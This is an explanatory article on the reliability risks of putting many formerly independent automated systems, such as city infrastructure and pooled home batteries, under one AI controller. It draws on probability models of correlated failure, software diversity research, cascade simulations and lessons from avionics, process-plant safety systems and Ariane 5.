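# Risks of one AI controller coordinating many formerly independent automated systems

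## What it means to put separate systems under one AI controller

Automated systems run much of the machinery that people depend on, from power stations to trading desks. Most have their own controller, a program or device that reads sensors and issues commands to one set of machines. Some owners have begun to replace many of these controllers with a single one, increasingly an AI. This affects how the machines fail as well as how they work, because some of their safety came from being separate.

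A hypothetical city runs 20 automated systems, including traffic signals, buses, street lights, water pumps, flood gates, car chargers, batteries and the heating of public buildings. Different firms installed them over thirty years, and each controller handles one job. The city council then puts one AI in control of all 20. No real city is known to have done this, and no single AI is known to run a whole power grid or financial market, so most evidence about the risks comes from arrangements that only partly resemble this one.

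### Three forms of sharing

The AI in this city has *unified control*, meaning that one decision-maker issues commands to systems that each used to have their own controller. It slows the pumps, holds the buses and discharges the batteries. The old controllers may still be installed, but they only execute its commands.

The council could have chosen either of two similar-looking arrangements. One is a *shared model*, in which each of the 20 systems runs its own copy of one AI model and no copy commands another. The copy at the waterworks would receive nothing from the copy at the bus depot, though both would come from the same training and probably have the same weaknesses. The other is a *shared platform*, in which the systems decide separately but depend on the same cloud service, network or update channel. For example, the council could have kept 20 different controllers from 20 firms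 and moved them all onto one cloud service.

Suppose a rain gauge sticks and reports a cloudburst on a dry day, and the AI model has a weakness that lets such readings through. Under unified control, the controller acts on the false reading across all the systems, closing the flood gates, diverting the buses and holding the batteries' charge in reserve. With a shared model, the copy at the flood gates makes the mistake, and any other copy that receives rain data may make it too, but the copy that runs the street lights receives none and keeps working normally. With 20 different controllers on a shared platform, the error probably affects only the flood gates. But if the cloud service goes down, all 20 systems lose it at once, however good their own software is.

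This is why evidence about one form may not apply to another. An experiment in which copies of one model make the same mistake is direct evidence about shared models. Applying it to unified control takes a further argument, because a single controller can send one mistake to every unit without any agreement among copies. A cloud outage that stops thousands of machines is evidence about shared platforms, but hardly any about the quality of an AI's decisions. Real arrangements also mix the forms. Unified control nearly always involves a shared platform, because the commands have to travel over some network, but a shared platform can exist for decades without anyone at the centre issuing commands.

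*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) classifies the risks differently. It distinguishes failures of one widely adopted model or platform, simultaneous failures of several models, risks from AI built into large platforms, and risks from AI built into institutions such as law enforcement and finance. The paper uses this scheme to critique European law. For the city, the scheme is too coarse in one respect, because it puts a shared model and a shared platform in the same class although they need different remedies. Adding a second cloud provider ends the dependence on the first but does not fix a weakness in the model. The classes also don't depend on who issues the commands. The second class does show why buying 20 different models would not be enough, since models trained on similar data can fail together even if nobody has linked them.

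AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. In experiments, researchers call the one agent that serves every user or directs the other agents a *coordinator*, and it is a small-scale example of unified control.

### What separateness protects

Before the handover, a crash in the bus software makes people late for work but doesn't affect the water pressure. Engineers call this *fault containment*, which means that a fault in one part doesn't disturb the others. They can design for it, for example by giving the pumps their own computer and power supply, but the city got much of its containment by accident, from buying its systems at different times. The containment was never complete, since a flood that soaks the roadside cabinets can knock out signals and street lights together. That is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail because of one underlying fault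 or event. *Correlated failure* is the broader, statistical term for failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent, whether or not anyone has found the cause. Handing all 20 systems to one AI makes that AI a new common cause of possible failures across all of them.

The waterworks also has a float switch that cuts power to a pump when the tank is full, whatever the software commands. The switch is an *independent check*, a person or device that can stop an action and does not rely on the controller it checks. The switch still works after the handover, but less visible checks may be lost. Suppose the battery controller used to request permission from the substation's controller before charging at full power. Another firm had built the substation's controller and fitted it with its own sensors, and it sometimes refused. Once one AI does both jobs, the request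 and the permission come from the same data and the same model. An error in the request is then likely to recur in the permission, so the city has lost an independent check even though every device is still in place.

*Diversity* means differences in design, data or behaviour that make systems respond differently to the same event. In the city, chargers from different makers start at slightly different moments when the cheap night tariff begins. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, has estimated the effect of many chargers switching on at the same moment. It used a 2021 projection of 12 to 26 million electric cars in 2035 and assumed 7-kilowatt chargers. If 2% of them switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts, a more severe shock than Britain's loss of supply in August 2019. Charging software could cause such a jump by accident, when many chargers react to the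 same tariff, or through malice.

British law therefore adds some diversity through random delays. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger normally waits a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts or changes its rate. If the delays spread evenly over those ten minutes, NESO's jump becomes a rise of roughly 3 to 6 megawatts a second, which gives other equipment far more time to respond. (NESO still expected fast ramps of several gigawatts from price-driven demand.) The delay does not apply when a charger is providing certain balancing services to the grid, and a charger may skip its own delay if it has already had an equivalent one from elsewhere. The software company ev.energy offers to apply the delays from its own platform so that manufacturers don't have to. The chargers still start at different times as long as the platform works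 and nobody tampers with it, but the delays then come from one program rather than from each charger, which is where the regulations' basic design put them.

Keeping systems separate also limits what one breach can reach. An intruder in the old street-lighting system can darken the streets and do little else. Replacing 20 neglected controllers with one well-guarded controller may well shrink the city's *attack surface*, meaning the points through which an attacker can reach a system, but an attacker who gets in through any of those points can do more damage. A British government factsheet of March 2026, *Large load controllers*, describes a hypothetical case in which, on a day when the grid is already under strain, malware disables the control systems of a company that manages about 500 megawatts of flexible demand, and that demand suddenly drops away. How bad this gets depends on the *fallback*,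 which is what a system does when its controller is unavailable or uncertain, such as stopping or acting on local rules. Demand would drop as in the example if the appliances all stopped, but would stay roughly the same if they kept to their last schedule.

Ministers plan to regulate companies that control 300 megawatts or more in this way. *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, warns that a major compromise of one of these companies could have "cascading effects across the electricity network". The sector has no statutory cyber-security requirements, and the department expects the law to be in force around autumn 2027. The proposed rules would cover companies that create, change or time a control signal, but not manufacturers that only send firmware updates to the same appliances or telecoms networks that only carry the signals.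 The rules therefore target unified control and leave controllers to oversee much of the shared platform by managing their own suppliers.

### Why operators unify control

Separate controllers can issue conflicting commands. On a stormy evening, the city's traffic signals might hold green lights for buses heading towards an underpass that the flood gates have just sealed off, while the batteries sell power in the same hour that the chargers buy it. A single controller can resolve such conflicts before it sends any commands.

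A single controller can also use information that no one system has. Kraken, which sells software to energy utilities, runs large batteries, generators, electric cars and heat pumps together. Its *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) calls them "a single, coordinated system". The software tracks the grid and the power markets in real time and schedules when the batteries and cars charge. A charger in a garage has no data on how much spare power the country has or how heavily the neighbours are loading the local cable.

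Much of the financial case also depends on seeing the whole system at once. According to Kraken, the low-voltage networks that bring power to European homes typically run at between 2 and 21% of capacity, because utilities build them for brief peaks. Moving demand to off-peak hours fits more of it onto the existing wires and delays the cost of new ones. DESNZ has estimated that a household can save £330 a year from smart charging at home and more than £250 from running a heat pump flexibly on a suitable tariff. A household can get some of that saving without a central controller, by using a cheap night rate and a timer. The consultancy Brattle put the net savings from pooled batteries in California at up to $206 million by 2028, in a report commissioned by Sunrun and Tesla, two companies that run the pools. It is clear how pooling saves money, but most of these figures come from organisations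 that want the pools to grow.

A single controller also makes repair faster. When engineers find a fault in the city's AI, they correct it once and every system has the correction by morning, whereas previously they would have had to get fixes from 20 vendors. The British charger regulations allow something similar on a smaller scale. They require that an operator be able to change the maximum random delay remotely, so someone who noticed dangerous evening surges could raise it from 10 minutes to 30 across a whole fleet. Sending the wrong number would remove the spread in charging start times everywhere. A shared model or a shared platform also allows fast repair, so an operator who wants only that doesn't need unified control.

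### How far unification had gone by late 2026

Companies already coordinate large fleets of similar machines. In mid-2025, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the movements of its warehouse robots. Waymo puts a copy of the same driving software in each of its driverless taxis, so its fleet is closer to a shared model than to unified control. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid control rooms to help manage operations and support the human operators.

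Home batteries and car chargers are closer to the imagined city in one respect, because they belong to thousands of different households and each can work alone. A company called an aggregator manages them together from a central platform, and the industry calls the result a virtual power plant. Sunrun (2026) said in July that its Californian pool had grown from 16,000 customers in 2024 to more than 80,000 households with over 110,000 batteries, and that it coordinated every dispatch itself. The pool is under unified control in the ordinary sense, though it contains only one kind of device.

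On 6 October 2026, during a heat wave, Sunrun and Tesla together sent 745 megawatts from Californian homes to the grid. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch*, noted that this was more than most of the state's gas-fired peak plants can produce. Simon (2026), in *California just showed how home batteries will radically remake the grid*, cited an estimate that it would have powered every home in San Francisco and San Jose at peak hours. It is harder to say how much of this power a single decision-maker controlled. Tesla counted more than 600 megawatts from over 85,000 owners of its Powerwall battery, but Sunrun also operates many Powerwalls, and Sunrun's announcement did not separate the two companies' customers.

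Outside bodies also shared the companies' decision about when to run the batteries, and the pool was still divided by utility. Bonner (2026), in *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave*, described what triggered an earlier dispatch of about 140,000 batteries on 9 September. One state programme started automatically when the next day's wholesale price passed $200 per megawatt-hour. Under another programme, the utility PG&E called on batteries in its territory. Batteries enrolled in that programme with Southern California Edison did not run that evening. They ran the next day, when Edison called on them.

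Britain has gone further in combining different kinds of devices. Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) reports more than 270,000 controllable devices in March 2025, totalling 1.7 gigawatts. By December, the company's total, including generators and grid-scale batteries, had reached 5.7 gigawatts. Kraken typically controls a car or charger through the manufacturer's cloud service, so its unified control runs through several shared platforms. In March 2025, its engineers were still planning to make each device able to verify commands itself, in case someone compromises a cloud service, and to switch to another service if the original shuts down.

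These are all partial cases. Roberts (2026) points out in *Can distributed energy work around American utilities?* that very little of the equipment in the United States that could join such a pool has done so. In June, Renew Home (2026) announced an agreement with Sunrun and Tesla to offer more than 16 gigawatts to data centres and utilities, but it sets up a framework for combining the three companies' resources, not a single controller. British policy also assumes that customers can override the controls. Even Kraken's pool, the most varied of them, controls only when its devices draw and supply power, and has no AI that also runs traffic signals and flood gates.

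## How shared control changes the probability of many failures at once

Putting 20 systems under one controller can leave the average number of failures unchanged and still make a day with many failures thousands of times more likely. Simple probability models show how this can happen. They also give reasons to doubt that separate controllers were ever fully independent, which affects how much a city loses by merging them.

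### The same average with different extremes

Suppose each of the city's 20 systems fails on a given day with probability 0.01. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day, or about one every five days. This holds whether the systems fail independently or all together, because expected values add. Independent failures mostly come one at a time. If the systems fail only together, then on average the city loses all 20 on one day in 100 and has no failures on the other 99.

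If 20 systems fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of exactly k failures that day is C(20,k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k), where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of 20. Summing this from k = 5 to k = 20 gives the chance of five or more failures, which is about 0.0000014, or 1 in 730,000. That is roughly one day in 2,000 years. If the systems always fail together, the chance is 1 in 100, or three to four days a year.

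Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If the only harm from each failure is a fixed repair fee, the city pays the same on average whether the systems fail independently or together. But if repair crews can handle only four failures a day, any other failed systems stay down overnight. The average number left down is 0.0000014 a day if the systems fail independently and 0.16 if they all fail together, which is over 100,000 times as many.

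If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, shared control makes the harm less likely. An evacuation plan, for example, might need all 20 systems, including signals, buses, pumps and gates, to work at once. If each system is down on 1% of days, at least one is down on 18% of days when they fail independently (1 − 0.99^20), but on only 1% of days when they all fail together.

Real arrangements fall between these extremes. In the middle column below, one in ten of each system's failures comes from a fault that stops all 20 systems, and the other nine occur independently.

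| | Independent | One failure in ten shared | All fail as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average failures a day beyond the crews' four | 0.0000014 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared across systems, a day with five or more failures becomes about 730 times more likely, but a day with none becomes only slightly more likely.

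The table holds each system's daily failure rate at 0.01, but a good central controller may well fail less often than 20 neglected separate ones. If it failed on one day in 1,000 and nothing else went wrong, the city would have a tenth as many system failures as before, but five or more systems would still fail at once about 730 times as often. To match the old odds of that happening, the controller would have to fail no more than about once in 730,000 days, which would be very hard to establish. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* that it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 730,000 with the same confidence would take about 3.4 million days without a failure. Simulated days are quicker to run, but they are evidence only to the extent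 that the simulation resembles the city.

Systems can fairly be described as failing as one when they share a controller and the fault is in the controller, or when they share a platform and the platform goes down. The description fits less well when they share a model, because the copies may receive different inputs. It doesn't fit a burst water pipe, whoever controls the pumps. The independent column also understates the chance of simultaneous failures under the old arrangement, which already had some common-cause failures.

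### Redundant units and the beta factor

Safety engineers have long had to estimate how often a backup fails along with the unit it backs up. Their usual tool is the *beta-factor model*. Take two flood pumps, either of which can do the job, and let each fail when needed with probability p. The model assigns a fraction β of each pump's failures to causes that disable both, such as a bad batch of lubricant. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, strikes each pump independently. The probability that both fail is then approximately

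βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. If the pumps were independent, both would fail with probability p², or one in a million, so sharing a tenth of the causes makes joint failure about 100 times more likely.

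Because the first term dominates, using better pumps with half the p only halves the chance of losing both, whereas it would quarter that chance if the pumps failed independently. Adding a third pump of the same kind cuts the chance of losing them all by less than 1%, because the lubricant ruins that one too. An engineer who wants a large improvement has to reduce β, for example by buying the second pump from another maker or having a different crew service it.

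The international standard for such safety systems, IEC 61508, contains a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reports that the answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. For two units with p = 0.001, a β between 0.5% and 10% makes joint failure 6 to 100 times more likely than if the units failed independently.

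Field data suggest higher values of β. Working with the operators' staff, Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, looking for dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had missed. They proposed β values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5 to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

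These estimates are rough. Of 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, 13 came from three shared events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each shared event as two failures gives 13%, and a third method, which depends on a guess about how many transmitters are in a group, gives 18%. The reviewers also counted failures as shared when the components served different safety functions, which tends to raise the estimates.

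The study covers valves, dampers and sensors that share a design, an environment or a maintenance routine. It is evidence that common-cause failures are frequent among devices that no single controller commands. It is less relevant to unified control because Hauge and colleagues had too few usable records to include logic units, which are the part a city replaces when it installs one AI. These data therefore can't be used to check the lower range that the standard gives for logic.

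### Why separately written programs fail together

The beta-factor model takes β as given and does not explain why two controllers should share failures if different people built them, in different buildings, with no common parts. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives an explanation for software. It proves that programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

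Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for the flood gates. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on a particular input x, such as a certain pattern of rainfall readings. The city picks two of these programs at random and independently. On the input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² across inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Statisticians write this average as E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and rearranging that definition gives

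E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product of the two programs' average failure rates, which would be the probability that both fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. When it is positive, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

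Suppose the rain gauge is stuck on 1% of the occasions when a decision about the gates is needed, that a stuck gauge makes half of all the programs fail, and that nothing else makes any of them fail. An average program then fails 0.5% of the time. If two teams' programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.005² = 0.000025 of occasions, or 1 in 40,000. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of occasions, or 1 in 400, because if one has failed, the gauge must be stuck, and the other has an even chance of failing too. Two identical copies of an average program would fail together on 1 occasion in 200. Hiring a second team therefore halves the risk, whereas independent failures would cut it by a factor of 200.

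Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how variation in difficulty affects systems that take a majority vote. They assumed a population of programs in which nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures, one program in ten fails on the hardest inputs, and an average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the voting system below one failure in a billion runs, but with this variation in difficulty it takes 17. If more than half of the programs fail on some inputs, adding voters makes a wrong answer more likely on those inputs, and in extreme cases a larger voting system fails more often than a single program.

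The theorem depends on few assumptions, but its numbers come from invented distributions of difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that a new project could ever measure it, because that would require testing many independently written programs on the same inputs. The results are also averages over all the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair of programs may do much better or worse. The qualitative prediction has held up well. In several experiments, including a well-known one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs from separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

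The model describes the city before the handover, when separate controllers ran different software. In the limiting case, the systems share one AI model, so they all run the same program. Under unified control, there is no second program whose output could differ. Both arrangements lose less protection against simultaneous failures than it seems, because the old controllers were already failing together on the hard inputs.

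### Choosing methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams draw their programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager deliberately makes the teams work differently, for example with different programming languages and test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

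E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so using different methods could in principle make the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

It is hard to make programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, even by building them with different methods. Suppose the programs control gates that face two kinds of trouble, a stuck gauge and a lost radio link, each on 1% of occasions. Programs built by method A fail on 40% of stuck gauges and 10% of lost links, and for method B the figures are reversed. Every program therefore fails 0.5% of the time. Two programs built by method A fail together on about 1 occasion in 590, and one of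 each kind on 1 in 1,250, so mixing the methods roughly halves the risk. If failures were independent, the figure would be 1 in 40,000. To get below that rate with the same average failure rate, each method would have to fail on fewer than about 1 in 400 cases of the trouble that the other handles badly. The threshold is so low because both methods handle the other 98% of occasions easily, which raises the covariance of their failures.

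Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation between methods was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in an experiment they call rather contrived, in which errors were planted deliberately. They think that any two real methods probably differ somewhat, and that forced diversity therefore usually works better than diversity that arises by chance. But they see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

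If a system works as long as one of its programs is right, and the methods used to build the programs are equally good, it is best to divide the programs evenly among the methods. With five programs and three methods, two from A, two from B and one from C is better than a set with three from A. There is no such simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote, and Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which mixing methods makes the vote worse. Even if method B is very different from method A, its programs may fail so often that a pair with one program from each method is less reliable than a pair from A.

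Repairs can also make systems less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the debugging of several versions of a program, which makes each version more reliable but may make them more alike. A city that kept 20 different controllers but corrected them all against one list of known faults would face the same tradeoff, because the faults missing from the list would be the ones most likely to remain in all of them.

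The advantage of using 20 different AI models instead of one therefore depends on whether the models tend to fail on different inputs, which similar training data would make less likely. Before paying for variety, the city can test for the covariance in the formula by running the candidate models on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together.

### When errors add up

Many control errors are matters of degree. A heating controller that draws slightly too much power has not failed, but the cable feeding the district carries the sum of all such errors. The right measure here is the variance of the average error, which adding more controllers cannot reduce below a certain minimum.

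Let N controllers each make an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as N grows because unrelated errors cancel, but the second part, ρσ², stays the same however many controllers there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI trading agents and measures the second part at roughly half the variance of a single model.

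Suppose each of the city's 20 systems typically misjudges its power draw by 10 kilowatts (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by about 45 kilowatts. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the total is typically off by about 145 kilowatts, and if all 20 systems make the same error, by 200. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging the errors of any number of systems reduces the typical error no more than averaging those of two independent systems would.

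A single controller that applies one misjudgement to everything has a correlation of 1, but it may judge better than any of the 20 did because it has all their data. By the formula, if the old controllers were independent, the new one must cut the typical error from 10 kilowatts to about 2.2 to put the cable at no greater risk. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.5, cutting it to about 7.2 is enough. So a city whose separate controllers all run copies of one model loses much less protection by unifying them than a city with 20 unrelated programs does.

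The formula assumes that the controllers are equally accurate and that their errors are equally correlated. It measures only the scatter of those errors. If every controller always overestimates by 5 kilowatts, the variance doesn't change, but the cable carries an extra 100 kilowatts.

Correlation is also a poor guide to how often many systems fail on the same day. In the middle column of the earlier table, where a tenth of the failures come from a fault that stops everything, the correlation between any two systems' failures is about 0.1. The correlation can also be 0.1 when a common condition such as heat gradually raises and lowers every system's risk. If that risk follows a beta distribution (a standard bell-like or skewed curve) with the same average of 0.01, five or more systems fail on about 1 day in 145, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the table. But all 20 fail on only about 1 day in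 500 million. Two cities could therefore measure the same correlation and need different emergency plans. Eckhardt and Lee similarly objected to describing software faults with a single correlation coefficient, and preferred to use the whole distribution of difficulty.

### Failures that spread through links

In all of these models, systems fail together because they have something in common. A failure can also pass from one system to the next, as when a power line trips and overloads its neighbours. Links between systems spread failures this way, but they can also relieve overloads. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied how these two effects balance.

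Brummitt and colleagues used a standard model of cascades called a sandpile. Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall at random on the nodes of a network. A node with more grains than it can hold topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Most of these cascades are small, but a few reach nearly the whole network. The researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each, in which every node had three neighbours in its own network, and varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network.

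As the share of nodes linked to the neighbouring network rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a given network fell by around 70%. This was because the neighbouring network absorbed excess load. Above that share, the chance rose again, because cascades could enter from the neighbouring network and load that had left could return. Each new link also raised the capacity of the two nodes it joined, so the system held more load that a cascade could release.

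Adding links between the networks made the largest cascades across the combined system grow, even in the range where it made each network safer. Most of this growth came from the capacity that the new links added. When the researchers turned existing internal links into external ones instead, the largest cascades hardly grew. The best amount of connection also depended on the size of the cascade, since isolated networks had the fewest small ones. It also differed between networks of unequal capacity. In one simulation, the network with less capacity did best with about 5% of its nodes linked to the other, and the one with more capacity did best with about 30%.

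In other models, which Brummitt and colleagues cite, a node stops working when it loses a node it depends on in another network, and risk only rises with interdependence. The results differ from the sandpile model's because a link that carries load can offer relief, while a link that one side cannot work without offers none. A power cable between two districts is closer to the first kind, but a city's dependence on a shared platform is mostly the second, because a pump controller that loses its cloud service cannot pass the problem on.

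The 7.5% figure is therefore no guide to how many systems a city should connect. Brummitt and colleagues tested their model on the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes, and found that adding links again reduced the largest cascades within one grid. But they acknowledge that sand does not follow the laws that govern electric current. The simulated networks also have no controller. A real controller might disconnect a link as soon as a cascade began, or overload hundreds of nodes with a single wrong command.

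## What engineers found when they merged aircraft, plant and reactor controls

Engineers in aviation, the chemical industry and nuclear power have been merging separate controls for decades, and have had to work out which protections they lose by doing so. None of their controllers was an AI, and few of the mergers produced unified control. For example, an aircraft computer that hosts several functions is a shared platform, while a main unit and a backup that run the same program are closer to a shared model.

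### Moving aircraft functions onto shared computers

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each flight function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, which sets engine power. These systems exchanged data but shared little else, so a fault in one was unlikely to reach another. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a 1999 report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the computer scientist John Rushby calls fault containment "inherent" in this arrangement, meaning that nobody had to design it or prove that it worked.

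It was also wasteful. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and a single faulty one might be enough to prevent take-off. Manufacturers therefore began to put several functions on one set of computers, an approach called integrated modular avionics. Since any working processor can then host any function, the aircraft can fly safely with more of them broken. (In 1999, the computers assigned functions to processors only at start-up, and reassignment in flight was still a prospect.)

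Separating the controls also made aircraft less safe. Thrust and pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, with no higher-level function coordinating them. In turbulence, each could keep upsetting the other's corrections. Designers added special modes to deal with this, but the modes sometimes failed to carry out the pilot's command, and there were so many that they confused crews. Rushby links such confusion to numerous fatal crashes and other incidents, and considers the original division of functions largely an accident of history. This is evidence for unified control, but it concerns two variables that constantly affect each other, and systems such as a city's street lights and water pumps need much less coordination.

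### What partitioning has to restore

When functions share a computer, a faulty one might take up all the processor's time, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to another function's equipment. This can be worse than the processor stopping, because the damaged function may keep running and do the wrong thing. *Partitioning* means using hardware and software to prevent such interference. Under Rushby's proposed "Gold Standard", partitioning should contain faults as well as if each function had its own processor, its own devices and dedicated lines to the other functions.

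Partitioning in space means that software in one partition cannot change another partition's program or private data, or command its private devices. Engineers usually enforce this with a memory management unit, a circuit that checks each memory access against a table of permitted addresses. A small trusted program called the kernel maintains the table. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel also saves the working values of the old partition and restores those of the new one.

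Partitioning in time means that one partition cannot affect the service another gets from a shared resource, including how often a function gets the processor, how long it waits and how much the wait varies. One way to ensure this is to give every partition a time slot of fixed length. If the display software gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only its own slots, and the autopilot still runs on schedule.

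Partitions also make certification cheaper. Regulators demand more assurance for software whose failure could do more harm. Without partitions, weather-radar software on the autopilot's computer would need as much scrutiny as the autopilot, because a fault in the radar software could disable the autopilot too. Rushby advises using partitions even when all the software has passed the strictest scrutiny, because it is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job.

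If the city moved its 20 old control programs onto one server, good partitions could restore most of the fault containment that separate machines provided. Partitions would not help if the server itself failed, so the city would also need spare hardware. The programs would also share a new component, the partitioning mechanism, which could itself fail. Rushby warned that a stray particle could flip one bit in a memory management unit and make one partition write systematically into another's memory.

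### Why plants keep the shutdown system apart

A chemical plant typically has two kinds of automatic control. The process control system holds temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. The safety shutdown system acts only when a reading passes a dangerous limit, closing valves or stopping pumps. The international standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, requires enough separation that the control system cannot compromise the shutdown system, unless the plant builds both to that standard. If one device's failure could both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, the two systems may share the device only after an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable.

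A process controller can itself cause the emergency that the shutdown system is meant to stop. Suppose a controller fault overpressurises a vessel once in ten years, and a separate shutdown system misses one such event in 1,000. The vessel then ruptures about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose engineers put both functions in one unit, and one controller fault in 100 also disables the shutdown. Ruptures become about 11 times as frequent, or roughly one in 900 years. This calculation applies the beta-factor model to a controller and its safety system.

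Engineers who favour integration point out that one system is cheaper to buy, maintain and train for than two. Combining the systems also removes the custom data link between them, which can contain errors. Operators see every alarm on one screen, timestamped by the same clock. The combined system can also compare readings from both sets of sensors and detect drift sooner. Better control might prevent many emergencies from starting.

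If integration halved the number of controller failures in the example, ruptures would still be more than five times as frequent as with separate systems. But that result assumes that one failure in 100 disables both functions. If the proportion were below about one in 1,000, the integrated unit would be safer. The disagreement is therefore about a very small proportion that is hard to measure. A plant can get many of the benefits of integration without resolving it, by letting the shutdown system send readings to the controller over a one-way link. Separate shutdown systems are still vulnerable, as the Triton attack on one of them showed.

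### How a check stops being independent

A plant can lose an independent check through a series of changes that each look sensible. For example, a vessel might start with a controller and a shutdown system that share nothing.

Engineers first connect the controller and the shutdown system to the better of the two pressure gauges, because the gauges sometimes disagree and cause false shutdowns. If that gauge sticks at a normal reading, the controller may keep raising the pressure, and the shutdown system receives no high reading to act on. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the airflow. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this an egregious case of a hazard that the safety requirements failed to deal with.

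Next, the plant replaces both computers with new ones from a single supplier. They are separate machines but use the same software library, and a bug in how it handles an unusually large number can stop both at once. Partitions wouldn't prevent this, because they keep a fault in one program from corrupting another but don't keep the same fault from occurring in both.

The plant then puts one operator in charge of both systems. During maintenance, that person can switch off the shutdown function from the same screens that display the controller's data. An operator who wrongly believes that a high pressure reading is false will both leave the pressure alone and suppress the shutdown. A city AI allowed to change the limits on its own safety devices would be in a similar position.

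Even if the plant undoes all these changes, the two systems may still share an assumption. For example, both design teams may have taken the reaction's maximum gas release rate from the same document. If a new catalyst doubles that rate, the controller cannot hold the pressure and the shutdown valves open too slowly. An inspector would still find separate devices that all work as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this kind of error deserves the most attention. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and they trace the failures instead to requirements that did not cover all the hazards.

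### Ariane 5: a backup with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two units that measured its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a standby. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down about 37 seconds into the launch sequence. The standby stopped first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle.

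The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown to the conversion of a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and it was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, for which engineers had developed the software. The calculation was useful only before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight to meet an Ariane 4 requirement. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error. They left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

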